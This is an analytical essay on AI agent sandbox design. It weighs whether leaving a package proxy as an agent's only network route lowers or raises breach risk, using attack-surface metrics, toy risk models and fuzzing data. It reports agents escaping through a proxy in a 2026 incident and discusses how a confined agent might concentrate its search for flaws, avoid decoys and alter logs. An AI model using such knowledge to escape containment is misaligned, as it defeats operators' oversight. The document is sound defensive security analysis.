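# Limiting an AI agent to a single interface: does it raise or lower the risk of a breach?

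## One permitted interface and a persistent agent: the question and the terms

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line, over many steps. Operators usually run an agent inside a sandbox, an environment that confines the code the agent runs. Most programming tasks need packages from outside the sandbox, which are libraries that programmers publish in public collections called registries. Many operators therefore block all network access except for one route. Often that route is a package proxy, a server that fetches and stores packages so that the sandbox doesn't need to contact the internet. The agent can keep sending requests to the proxy for as long as it runs. A breach occurs when the agent reaches something the operator built the sandbox to keep from it. Does closing every other route make a breach more or less likely?

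*Trusted Network Mode*, a documentation page for the open-source agent project Moltis, describes three options for a sandbox's network access. By default, the project's sandboxes have no network, which is the safest setting but breaks any task that has to install a package or fetch data. An open network defeats much of the sandbox's purpose, since a malicious command could send data out or download further tools. The middle option is a filtering proxy that carries all outbound traffic and connects only to domains the user has approved.

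Large AI companies use similar arrangements. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI describes the research environment in which it trained and evaluated models. Each run had its own container with a command line, Python and package installation. OpenAI designed the environment to get packages from internal mirrors instead of public registries, partly to reduce direct contact with the outside and partly for reliability. Depending on the workload, some runs had no internet access or tools, while others could also read web content through a central cache. Anthropic lets new cloud environments for its coding agent reach package registries by default, and warns that installs fail if the user turns network access off.

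### The path of a package request

Suppose the agent enters an install command. The installer, like any ordinary program, cannot access the disk or the network card directly. It has to make a system call, a request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware. The sandbox determines which kernel receives that call. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the kernel of the host, the machine on which it runs. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a hypervisor, the software that runs the simulation, separates it from the host. Dill writes in *Container vs virtual machine?*, a security firm's glossary entry, that a virtual machine is heavier but has a hard boundary, while a container's isolation depends on its configuration.

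The installer's request then travels to the proxy, which checks it against an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, before making the outside connection on the sandbox's behalf. The allowlist described in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, has ordered rules covering the host, path and type of request, then presets for common registries, then a final rule that denies everything else. Because the proxy inspects each request inside the encrypted connection, a rule can permit downloads from a site but forbid uploads to it. Even with these rules, the researchers switched the network off for tasks that could do without it.

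"One permitted interface" thus nearly always describes only the network. The agent can still reach the kernel's system calls, or the hypervisor, however few network routes are left. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, treats communication with other machines as a separate boundary from the one that protects the host. *Network policies*, documentation from the container software company Docker, also separates the two, describing network rules as one layer and the virtual machine as the primary isolation. The attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can send data to a system or receive data from it, therefore includes the kernel or hypervisor interface as well as the network.

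A flaw is a defect in software or configuration that could let an attacker do something forbidden. In a package proxy, it might be a programming error that makes the proxy accept a request it should refuse, or a setting that gives every sandbox more rights than it needs. Publicly reported flaws usually receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a shared catalogue. For example, CVE-2024-21626 is a flaw, since patched, in runc, a program that many agent sandboxes use to run containers (Rashidi, 2026, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers). A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker when someone exploits it. It has no catalogue entry and no patch, so an operator can install every available update and still have zero-days in the proxy.

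Fuzzing is a way to look for flaws in software by sending it many generated inputs to provoke failures. A tester fuzzing the package proxy would send it millions of malformed requests and record which ones made it crash. An agent can do that too, but it can also read an error message and choose its next request accordingly. Whether it has any reason to is a separate question. *SideKernel* treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, and its design does not depend on whether the cause is hostile text in a web page or the model's own mistake.

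### An allowlist is not a trust boundary

A trust boundary separates what the operator trusts from what the operator does not, and some mechanism has to check whatever crosses it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) places the boundary between the container and the host, and counts an agent as having crossed it when the agent reads a particular file on the host.

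An allowlist is a weaker limit. It controls which addresses the agent's traffic may go to, but not what the service at each address does with that traffic. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), an analysis by a maker of software-development tools, points out that a package proxy authenticates callers, has vulnerabilities and connects to the public internet. An agent that takes over the proxy can reach whatever the proxy can. Agents in OpenAI's runs did this between May and July 2026, through a package proxy that Green's *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) describes as their only permitted way out. *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access*, from the software news site InfoQ, concludes more generally that approved services become part of the agent's effective attack surface. GitLab advises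 operators to treat any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it faced the internet.

The allowlist also makes it unclear what counts as one interface. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents in locked-down environments, a firewall rule rejects all traffic that bypasses a single proxy. The proxy allows a fixed list of 205 domains, some of which cover any number of subdomains. The agent therefore has one interface if we count proxies, but more than 200 if we count destinations. Counting destinations is also imprecise because, as Docker's *Policies* warns, permission to reach a broad domain such as github.com covers everything on it, including whatever its users have uploaded.

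The filter itself is software and can have bugs. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security startup AIR found a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a product for running code in isolation. The flaw could let an agent send data outside the approved networks. This could happen even if the list of approved destinations were correct.

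### Two intuitions

*Building Internet Firewalls* (Zwicky, Cooper and Chapman, 2000) argues for a choke point, a single channel that all traffic has to use. It answers the objection that this puts all the eggs in one basket by arguing that a defender can guard one channel carefully, but with many to watch will probably guard none of them well. By the same reasoning, limiting an agent to one interface prevents it from using flaws in services it cannot contact, and leaves the operator with one program to patch and one log to read. GitLab adds that package proxies normally have monotonous traffic, with short connections, small downloads and requests that mostly succeed. Anything else should stand out if somebody is monitoring the traffic.

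The opposite intuition is equally reasonable. The same textbook, *Building Internet Firewalls*, warns that smart attackers look for the weak point in a wall and concentrate on it. If the operator leaves only a proxy open, the agent will spend on it the hours it would have spent on other routes. This movement of effort to another interface after one is closed is called displacement. The remaining interface may also be a large program. An installer only downloads files, but GitLab notes that a package proxy can also have administrative and configuration functions. A single interface on a network diagram may therefore give the agent dozens of interfaces to send requests to.

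One argument is about how many flaws the agent can reach and the other is about how thoroughly it searches for them, so they can both be right about the same sandbox. If closing other routes leads the agent to spend more time on the proxy, the overall risk rises only if that extra time reveals flaws the agent would otherwise have missed, and if those flaws add more risk than closing the routes removes. Whether this happens is an empirical question that depends on how quickly the returns on further searching diminish.

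### Three comparisons that get confused

Much of the disagreement about single interfaces comes from people comparing different things. An operator may keep one component unchanged and remove the others, give one component the work of several, or choose between one interface and none.

Removing other interfaces is the clearest test of the two intuitions. Suppose the operator removes the web cache from one of OpenAI's workloads that had both a cache and a package mirror. The mirror's code and its flaws stay the same. Only the agent's alternatives change, so any rise in the risk at the mirror has to come from displacement.

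Consolidation is messier because it changes the component that remains. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* has presets for Python, Ubuntu, JavaScript, Go and Rust packages, and for files from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. If such a proxy has to interpret each registry's formats rather than just pass traffic along, every addition brings more code that could be wrong. The remaining component may also gain privileges. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, in which an agent can change the cluster only through tool servers that sit behind a gateway and hold the credentials. This gives the operator a good place to inspect what the agent does, but it also gives the agent a valuable target. If breaches rose after such a change, the cause might be the added code and credentials rather than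 the agent's concentrated search of one interface.

The choice between one interface and none is easier to settle on security grounds, at least on the network side, because an agent cannot exploit a proxy to which it cannot send data. However, having no interface makes the agent less useful. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for its Codex coding agent, describes a way to reduce this loss. Setup scripts first install packages with full internet access, and the agent then runs with internet access off by default. If the agent later needs another package, it has to do without unless the user has turned access back on.

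OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing*, a post by a company that sells agent software, shows how easily the comparisons get confused. It blames the July 2026 incident on the proxy and recommends giving an agent no outbound network path at all, "even through a proxy". A few lines later it has the agent install packages from an internal registry, and suggests Artifactory, the product OpenAI was using. The agent therefore still has one interface, and the post's actual proposal is to limit what the agent can reach through it by cutting the registry off from the internet, so that an agent that takes over the registry gains little. This is sensible advice, and GitLab gives a milder version of it by telling operators to limit the proxy's own connections to the registries it serves.

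### What an exhaustive search would be

Search effort is how much an attacker puts into looking for flaws, measured in test inputs, machine hours, tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) or money. Even an agent with unlimited patience will not try every possible input. A 100-byte request can take 256<sup>100</sup> forms, which is more than 10<sup>240</sup>, and a package proxy accepts far longer requests. And many flaws appear only after several requests in a particular order.

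It is more useful to define exhaustive search as a limiting case, in which the searcher makes enough effort to find every exploitable flaw it can recognise. A fuzzer that registers only crashes will not detect that the proxy has granted a request it should have refused, however long it runs, if the proxy does so without crashing. An agent that understands what the proxy should permit might notice at once. Two searchers can therefore exhaust the same interface and find different flaws, and a more capable model can find new flaws in an interface that an older one had exhausted.

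Real agents stop well short of the limit. In the experiments of Marchand and colleagues, the agent was given the task of escaping from its container. Nobody monitored it, and its only time pressure was a token cap, set at 2.5 million per attempt for the original models and 100 million for models tested later. The tasks used only documented classes of flaw, because zero-days are too open-ended to give a controlled measurement. If a search fails under these conditions, the interface may still have a flaw that this model did not find with this budget.

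Several kinds of evidence bear on how much difference the extra effort makes. Fuzzing campaigns record how many flaws testers find as machine time grows. In other experiments, researchers remove code or system calls from software and count what an attacker can still use. Other evidence comes from public research on escapes from containers, virtual machines and browsers, a growing set of tests in which AI agents try to leave a sandbox, OpenAI's detailed account of its own incident, and the vulnerability records of the products that operators leave open.

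## What theory predicts when all interfaces but one are closed

The usual theoretical argument for closing interfaces is that it shrinks the attack surface. Michael Howard of Microsoft turned this idea into a score for versions of Windows, and Howard, Pincus and Wing gave the score a formal basis in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. They count opportunities for attack instead of known bugs, because a count of known bugs leaves out undiscovered ones, which an attacker may well use.

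### Scoring the attack surface

The score adds up weights for 20 kinds of Windows feature. A network socket, a point where a program listens for connections, counts 1.0. A named pipe, a similar channel between programs, counts 0.8 because outsiders usually cannot reach it over the internet. A service, a program that runs in the background, counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, so a service that does both adds 2.1.

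Applying a security checklist to Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server installed lowered the score from 598.3 to 395.4. On Windows 2000, the score fell only from 342.2 to 305.1. The Code Red worm, which particularly threatened machines running that web server, did not affect the locked-down configurations. This is consistent with their lower scores, though one worm is weak evidence.

Howard and colleagues warn against reading much into the total score, because it adds together different kinds of things. Two systems can have the same score even if each has many weak points of a kind that the other lacks. The score also treats all sockets alike, but Howard and colleagues suggest that a socket carrying several complex protocols should count for more than a socket carrying one. A package proxy that serves several registries may well be such a socket.

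*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) replaced the list of Windows features with three categories that apply to any program. Methods are the functions in a program's code that receive data from outside or send data out. Channels are the connections an attacker can use to communicate with the program. Untrusted data items are stored files and records that both the program and the attacker can use. Each method, channel or data item adds its damage potential divided by effort to the program's attack surface. For a method, damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, since an attacker who takes over the method gains them. Effort depends on the access rights the attacker needs to use the method.

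The researchers used two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus, as test cases. They gave administrator privileges a value of 5 and an ordinary user's privileges a value of 3. For access rights, they used 1 if anyone can call the method and 3 if the caller has to log in. A method that runs as administrator and is open to anyone therefore contributes 5/1 = 5, while one that runs as an ordinary user and requires a login contributes 3/3 = 1. Courier has three channels, each with a damage potential of 1. Two are open to anyone on the network, and the third needs a local account, which has an effort value of 4. Together, the channels contribute 1/1 + 1/1 + 1/4 = 2.25.

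If Courier's administrator closes the unencrypted network channel, the score falls to 1.25. Every term in the sum is positive, so closing an interface always lowers the score. But the encrypted channel still contributes 1, even if every attacker who was using the other channel moves to it, because the score leaves out how much effort attackers put into each entry point. "Effort" in the ratio means the work of obtaining access rights, and Manadhata and colleagues make no assumptions about an attacker's capabilities or resources. They also stress that the score does not represent code quality, so a program with a large attack surface may have few flaws.

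The choice of weights can also change which system scores higher. The file-transfer server ProFTPD at first scored lower on methods than another, Wu-FTPD (312.99 against 392.33). It scored higher when the researchers widened the gaps between the values assigned to privilege levels enough.

Later versions of the measure have the same gap. *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tamimi and Lee, 2018) adapts it to systems such as power grids. It scores a process's exposure as its number of methods divided by one plus the number of protections that apply to it. A hypothetical package proxy with 600 methods and five protections would score 600/6 = 100, whether an agent probed it for a minute or a month. The score would double, however, if support for more registries doubled the number of methods.

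Operators may also overlook parts of the attack surface when they count it. In *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2021) examined 1,444 records of vulnerabilities and weaknesses and found 254 attack-surface components that earlier work had not described. The entry points they identified include plug-ins, configuration files, and the operations that install or update a program.

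### The surface that attackers have used

Nayak, Marino and colleagues (2014), in *Some Vulnerabilities Are Different Than Others*, object that nobody had tested attack-surface scores on computers in everyday use. They also point out that a smaller surface is not always safer, because adding a security mechanism to an operating system can enlarge its attack surface and still make it more secure.

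Nayak and colleagues instead propose the exercised attack surface, the number of distinct flaws that attackers try to exploit on a computer in a given month. If attackers send a thousand attacks through one flaw and ten through another, the exercised attack surface is two. They measured it with nearly 300 million reports from security software on 6.3 million computers over four years. Attackers had exploited only 15% of the publicly disclosed flaws in Windows, Internet Explorer, Microsoft Office and Adobe Reader combined, and no more than 35% in any one of these products. A few flaws accounted for a disproportionate number of the attacks, and the older scores cannot represent this unevenness.

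*Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces* (Dumitraș, 2014) reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploited fell notably with Internet Explorer 7 and Adobe Reader 10. Both releases introduced a sandbox, and Internet Explorer 7 also dropped several older technologies to reduce its attack surface. Because the browser changed in both ways at once, the fall does not show how much the smaller attack surface contributed.

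The reports do not show that an agent will ignore 85% of the flaws in a package proxy, because they record only attempts that the security software recognised and blocked. An attack through an unknown flaw could easily be missing from them. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016) add in *A Survey on Security Metrics* that attackers may later use parts of the surface that they have not used before. Allodi (2015) distinguishes "general" attackers, who rely on a handful of attacks and ignore most flaws, from "dedicated" ones, who aim at a particular system and will look for other ways in, including zero-days. Criminals who attack millions of computers can leave the difficult flaws alone because there are enough easy victims. An agent with one permitted interface has no other target, so if it wants to get out, it will behave more like a dedicated attacker.

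### Small, separate and always checked

Another, older argument for having few interfaces is that people can only check small things thoroughly. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles on the premise that no one knows how to build a system without flaws.

One of them, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. This matters especially for protection mechanisms, because normal use does not reveal their errors. Programmers who install packages have no reason to ask the proxy for things it should refuse, so it may seem to work perfectly for years with a serious flaw in it. Somebody has to inspect the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much of it.

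Another principle, least common mechanism, is to minimise the machinery that users share and all depend on. Anything they share could carry information between them, and it has to be good enough for all of them. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer to give each user a separate copy of a function, so that users can avoid harm from a mistake in someone else's copy.

These principles conflict when many sandboxes share one package proxy. The operator has one program to check instead of several, but every sandbox depends on it. An operator who strictly followed least common mechanism would give each sandbox its own small proxy, or a read-only set of packages and no proxy.

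*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, considers a malicious user who is allowed to run arbitrary programs on a shared computer, a threat much like a hostile agent. Anderson proposes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The checking mechanism must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

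A package proxy comes closest to being always invoked. If a firewall rejects all traffic that bypasses the proxy, as in *Permission Denied*, every network request has to go through the proxy's checks. System calls don't go through the proxy, so at best it is a reference monitor for the network. Even its network coverage may have gaps. Anderson argues that if some programs can run without the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards. In a package proxy, this would apply to administrative functions and to the code that fetches packages using the proxy's own internet access. Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, so if the operator withdraws permission for a package, the proxy must stop handing out its stored copy.

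The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so the agent cannot edit its files directly. But the proxy is tamperproof only if it has no flaw that lets the agent run code on it, because that code could change the checks. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over the proxy that was meant to confine them.

The proxy is furthest from meeting the size requirement. Anderson judged one operating system of the time too large to qualify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software. A package proxy that authenticates callers, interprets several registries' formats and has an administrative interface is probably too large to analyze completely. A filter that only compares each request with a short list of permitted forms might be small enough, and the operator could put one in front of the proxy to keep the agent away from most of the proxy's functions. A permitted request could still exploit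 a flaw in the code that handles it.

Anderson believed that testing cannot make up for size. Teams of hired attackers can reveal flaws, but if they find none, the system's security is still unknown. Anderson knew of no team that had failed to break in.

Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss the work factor, a principle from physical security that compares the work needed to get past a mechanism with the attacker's resources. This comparison is easy for some mechanisms, such as passwords. There are 26<sup>4</sup> = 456,976 four-letter passwords, which is plenty if the attacker has to type each one, but a computer that tries a million a second can try them all in under half a second. For most protection software, however, the attacker has to search for an error in the implementation, and Saltzer and Schroeder consider it very hard to estimate how long that will take. The calculations that follow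 depend on that time, so they can illustrate the argument but cannot predict the risk of a real proxy.

### Five components and a fixed amount of effort

Suppose an agent can reach several components, meaning the software behind each interface, and needs to breach only one of them. Let S<sub>i</sub>(b) be the chance that component i survives when the agent spends effort b on it. If the components fail independently, then

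risk of a breach = 1 − S<sub>1</sub>(b<sub>1</sub>) × S<sub>2</sub>(b<sub>2</sub>) × … × S<sub>n</sub>(b<sub>n</sub>)

where b<sub>1</sub> to b<sub>n</sub> add up to the agent's total effort. Closing an interface sets the effort on that component to zero, and a component that receives no effort is certain to survive.

An agent that allocates its effort optimally cannot gain from losing options. If the operator closes four of five components, the agent has to put all its effort into the one that remains, which it could already do when all five were open. This is true whatever the survival chances are, as long as the total effort and the remaining component stay the same.

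Closing all interfaces but one can help an agent that spreads its effort evenly, because the closure may force it to concentrate on a weak component. In a made-up example, an agent has 100 units of effort and five components to attack. One is weak, with a breach rate of 0.02 per unit of effort, and four are strong, with a rate of 0.001. If the rate r stays constant, a component's chance of surviving b units is e<sup>−rb</sup>. If the agent puts 20 units into each component, the total is 20 × 0.02 + 4 × 20 × 0.001 = 0.48, so the risk of a breach is 1 − e<sup>−0.48</sup>, or about 38%. If the closure leaves only the weak component within reach, all 100 units go into it and the risk rises to 1 − e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 86%.

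| Components left open | Risk if effort is even | Risk if effort is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 38% | 86% |
| The weak one only | 86% | 86% |
| One strong one only | 10% | 10% |
| All four strong ones | 10% | 10% |

Leaving only the weak component open more than doubles the risk from an agent that would have spread its effort evenly. It does not change the risk from an optimal agent, which would have spent all its effort there anyway. Leaving only a strong component open lowers the risk from both.

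With constant rates, narrowing raises the risk from an even-spreading agent only if the component left open is worse than average. The average rate in the example is 0.0048, well above the strong components' rate and well below the weak one's. An operator who chose at random which component to leave open would face an average risk of (86% + 4 × 10%) / 5, or about 25%, which is lower than the 38% from leaving everything open. The displacement argument therefore depends on some reason to expect operators to keep a bad interface. One possible reason is that operators keep the package proxy because agents need packages, and a component that does a lot of useful work may also have more code, more privileges and more flaws than the ones they close.

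The last two rows of the table are identical because all the strong components have the same constant rate. An agent does equally well whether it spends 100 units on one of them or 25 on each of four. Closing interfaces that are equally strong helps only if returns diminish, so that an agent confined to one component runs out of easy flaws to find.

A real agent is unlikely to match either column. It does not know the breach rates in advance, but it can read the responses to its requests and spend more time on the components that look promising. As agents get better at this, they move from the first column towards the second. The risk of a breach with all five components open rises towards 86%, and restricting the agent to one component redirects less wasted effort. The restriction can therefore help an agent most when it is bad at choosing where to search.

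### When the search is exhaustive

The example above assumes a constant breach rate, so the chance that a component survives falls towards zero as effort grows. That cannot be right for a component with no exploitable flaw. In the exhaustive limit, the agent has enough effort to finish searching every open component, so how it divides that effort no longer matters. S<sub>i</sub> is then the chance that component i has no exploitable flaw that the agent can recognise, and the risk of a breach is the chance that at least one open component has such a flaw.

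Suppose an agent has access to five interfaces, and each independently has a 90% chance of being flawless. The chance that all five are flawless is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%, so the risk of a breach is about 41% with all five open and 10% with only one open. If each interface has only a 1% chance of being flawless, the risk is almost 100% with all five open and 99% with one, so closing four interfaces lowers the risk by only about one percentage point.

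Narrowing from five interfaces to one reduces risk by the most percentage points when each component is about 67% likely to be flawless. The risk then falls from about 87% to 33%. The reduction is smaller when components are excellent, because there is little risk to remove, and when they are terrible, because the one that remains is probably flawed too.

Assuming that flaws are independent can overstate the benefit of closing interfaces. If all five components rely on the same library, a flaw in it may let the agent through any of them. In the extreme case, where either all the components have a flaw or none does, leaving one open carries the same risk as leaving all five open. But if the agent searches exhaustively and the remaining component is unchanged, closing the other four cannot raise the risk, because the agent has only a subset of the flaws it had before.

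### How attackers and defenders move their effort

The analysis so far assumes that the agent shifts its effort while the operator does nothing. Economists have studied how defenders behave when security depends on several people. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes systems by how individual effort determines reliability. Reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts in a total-effort system, on the smallest effort in a weakest-link system, and on the largest effort in a best-shot system.

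Five open interfaces, each maintained by a different team, form a weakest-link system. If four teams patch their software and the fifth does not, the agent can leave through the fifth team's service, and the other teams' extra work achieves little. Closing four interfaces frees those teams to work on the one that remains. That could turn the system into a total-effort one, where each hour of maintenance adds to the security of the same component. However, Varian warns that people may shirk when reliability is a public good. A proxy that five teams use and none owns could easily get less maintenance than five services with five owners.

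In the weak-component example, with only that component open, the operator would have to cut its breach rate by about three quarters, from 0.02 to 0.0048, to get back to the 38% risk from an even-spreading agent. Against an optimal agent, any reduction would be a net gain, because that agent was already concentrating on the weak component when the others were open.

In one model where attackers and defenders take turns, the defender decides each round which threats to protect against, and the attacker then uses the cheapest attack left. The attacker knows what each attack costs, but the defender is unsure. The defender may therefore reasonably wait to see where the attack comes and then fix that point. This saves the cost of guarding against attacks that never happen, but it only makes sense if the defender can tolerate the first loss. An operator who would consider a single breach a disaster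 has to find the weak component before the agent does, so having fewer components to examine is an advantage.

This kind of displacement occurred when British banks added chips to cards to protect shop payments and cash machine withdrawals. Criminals kept cloning cards but withdrew the money at foreign machines without chip protection, and losses from purchases made without the physical card rose much more than the banks had forecast. The banks could not close these other routes without losing business. An operator who closes every route but one leaves an agent fewer alternatives, though the agent may still attack the kernel or hypervisor as well as the proxy.

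### What can reverse the benefit

The result that an optimal agent cannot gain from a closure depends on everything else staying the same. Operators who close interfaces often change other things at the same time, and several of these changes can make a breach more likely than before.

The remaining component may grow if it takes over the work of the others. In the exhaustive example, a merged component containing all five original programs would have a 0.9<sup>5</sup> chance of being flawless, so the risk would return to 41%. Any new flaws in the code that joins the programs would raise it further. In the fixed-effort example, if only a strong component were left open, its breach rate would have to be 4.8 times as high for the risk to reach the even-spreading agent's original 38%, and 20 times as high to reach the optimal agent's 86%.

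Many agents may share the interface. Suppose ten agents each put 100 units of effort into attacking the same strong component, without duplicating one another's work. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 63%, compared with 10% for a single agent. Giving each agent its own proxy would not change this chance if the breach rates stayed the same and the proxies failed independently, but an agent that escaped would control only its own proxy. The principle of least common mechanism is meant to limit the danger of sharing one. A shared proxy that one agent has taken over could expose every sandbox that depends on it, and might also let the agents pass information to each other.

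Closing interfaces can remove decoys, which are services that look useful to an attacker but lead nowhere, and tripwires, which raise an alarm when touched. An agent might be unable to tell a weak proxy, with a breach rate of 0.02, from a decoy that raises an alarm at the same rate. If the agent alternates between them and the operator stops the run at the first alarm, the chance of a breach is about 43%. Removing the decoy raises that chance to 86%, because the decoy takes up half of the agent's effort and may also get it caught. An agent that recognises the decoy will ignore it, so removing it makes no difference.

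Operators who rely on alarms also need records that the agent cannot alter. Saltzer and Schroeder compare protection that relies on detecting break-ins to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but will leave visible damage. In a computer, however, a clever attacker may be able to repair the damage and erase the record. Logs that the proxy itself stores are therefore a poor way to detect an attack on the proxy.

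Closing an interface may remove part of the defence. Pendleton and colleagues give the example of uninstalling security software, which reduces the attack surface without necessarily improving security. Similarly, closing a sandbox's route for sending logs to a monitoring service would give the agent more time to work unnoticed, and closing the route that brings security updates to the remaining component would leave the agent more known flaws to use.

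Finally, the agent's total effort may rise. If it cannot finish its task through the proxy's permitted functions, it might keep trying for much longer than it would with several working services. With only a strong component open, the operator has a wide margin, because the agent would need 480 units of effort to reach a 38% chance of a breach and 2,000 units to reach 86%. If only the weak component is open, any effort beyond the original 100 units raises the risk from an optimal agent above its starting point, so the operator has no margin.

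## How the return on searching one component changes with effort

The five-component example assumed that an agent's hundredth unit of effort was as likely to succeed as its first. Fuzzing data are well suited to checking this, because testers have run fuzzers on the same programs for days or months and recorded when each new result appeared.

### Inputs as samples, behaviours as species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats a fuzzing campaign like an ecologist's survey of insects in a rain forest. Each input is a caught insect, and each distinct behaviour of the program is a species. A behaviour might be the path an input takes through the code and whether the program crashed. Some species turn up constantly and others once in a hundred million inputs.

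The tester wants to know how likely the next input is to show something new. The Good–Turing estimate uses the singletons, which are behaviours that exactly one input has shown. With f<sub>1</sub> singletons among n inputs,

chance that the next input shows something new ≈ f<sub>1</sub> / n

This is because any one input in the sample would have shown something new compared with the rest if it showed a singleton, and f<sub>1</sub> of the n inputs did.

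Suppose a tester sends a package proxy 10,000 requests and sees 40 kinds of behaviour, eight of them only once. The estimated chance that the next request shows a new behaviour is 8/10,000, or 0.08%, so finding one should take about 1,250 more requests. If the tester sends ten times as many requests, 100,000 in total, and only two behaviours have appeared just once, the estimate falls to 0.002% and the expected wait grows 40-fold, to 50,000 requests.

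Triggering an unknown flaw counts as a new behaviour if the tester's tools can recognise it, so the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes such a flaw. The true chance is usually much lower because most new behaviours are harmless.

Böhme ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 were singletons, meaning that only one input had followed them. That gives each new input a 7 in a million chance of finding a new path, or one new path roughly every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 singletons, and the expected wait for a new path had grown to 15 minutes. By the end of the week, 973 million inputs had produced 5,392 paths and no crashes.

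Böhme also estimates how many paths remain undiscovered from the numbers of paths seen exactly once and exactly twice. At 12 hours the estimate was about 1,430, too high by a factor of about three, as AFL found only 448 more in the rest of the week. At 24 hours it was about 110, too low by a similar factor, as roughly 300 followed.

These figures apply only to inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) applies the same formula to a program's users instead of a fuzzer, and stresses that the result depends on who does the sampling. A reassuring figure from the maker's fuzzing therefore does not limit what an agent will find by sending different requests.

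### Old flaws faster, new flaws slowly

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how discoveries grow with computing power. They ran LibFuzzer, a fuzzer from Google, for six hours on each of 263 open-source programs, with four repetitions. They did the same, with 20 repetitions, on 25 programs that each contain a known vulnerability. They also ran AFL for 96 hours on five programs and for 90 days on a sixth, the XML library libxml2. The campaigns took more than four years of processor time.

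Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by dividing the time one machine took by the number of machines. If one machine found a flaw after 64 minutes, they assumed 64 machines would have found it after one minute, as though the machines shared every useful input instantly.

Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new discoveries. For the known vulnerabilities, this logarithmic relationship explained more than 97% of the variation. The gains were smaller for some programs. On Wireshark, a network analyser, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

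Finding the same flaws sooner takes much less extra effort than finding new ones. With 512 machines, the time needed to make 166 campaigns crash fell from almost six hours to under a minute. However, the method guarantees this speedup for any program, because it divides every time stamp by 512. When Böhme and Falk ran 32 feedback-guided fuzzers at once without sharing discoveries between them, the group did not scale much better than 32 fuzzers that ignored feedback. The slowdown in new discoveries is better evidence, because it comes from the shape of the recorded curves.

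The two results are compatible. If each input has a small chance p of triggering a particular flaw, the chance of finding that flaw after n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. While this chance is small, it is close to np, so doubling the inputs roughly doubles it. Now suppose a proxy has ten flaws. One request in 1,000 triggers the easiest, one in 2,000 the next, one in 4,000 the one after that, and so on. The tester needs about 1,000 requests to find the easiest flaw and 512,000 to find the hardest, so each doubling of the requests finds about one more flaw. With 512 machines, the tester can still finish the whole search in the time one machine takes to send 1,000 requests.

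The exponential growth in effort depends on this wide spread of difficulty, and it disappears if all the flaws are equally likely to turn up or if there is only one. It also matters less to an agent, because a breach may need only one flaw. How hard the agent's task is depends on the easiest unpatched flaw, and until the agent is close to finding that flaw, its chance of success grows almost in proportion to its effort.

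In Böhme and Falk's patching example, Google's 25,000 machines stop finding flaws, so it uses 100 times as many for a month, then finds and fixes five critical flaws. They estimate that an attacker with twice the enlarged fleet would have about a 15% chance or less of finding another. This looks too low, because by their own law an attacker with 100 times the enlarged fleet would find up to five more. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so 15% is the chance that the first doubling reveals one particular flaw. The chance that it reveals at least one of five is about 56%.

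### The K/t law

Reliability engineers noticed the same slowdown by recording how often software failed. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*, explain a pattern that an earlier researcher had measured in IBM's mainframe operating systems. If testers fix every flaw they find, the failure rate after testing time t is roughly K/t. The constant K depends on the program's initial quality and on how much of it the tests cover. To make a large program run for 10,000 hours between failures, a team has to test it for at least about 10,000 hours.

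A flaw that causes failures at rate E survives t hours of testing with probability e<sup>−Et</sup>, so on average it contributes E × e<sup>−Et</sup> to the remaining failure rate. This contribution is largest when E = 1/t, at about 0.37/t. Testers have almost certainly removed the flaws with rates far above 1/t, and flaws with rates far below 1/t hardly ever cause a failure. If the flaws' rates are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, the number of flaws near this peak stays about the same as t grows, and their combined failure rate falls as K/t, where K is a constant, instead of exponentially. The approximation holds when testers have run far more tests than the program had flaws, but far fewer than it has possible input states.

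If flaws are discovered at a rate of K/t, the total found grows with the logarithm of t. Böhme and Falk found this curve, in which each doubling of effort yields the same number of new flaws.

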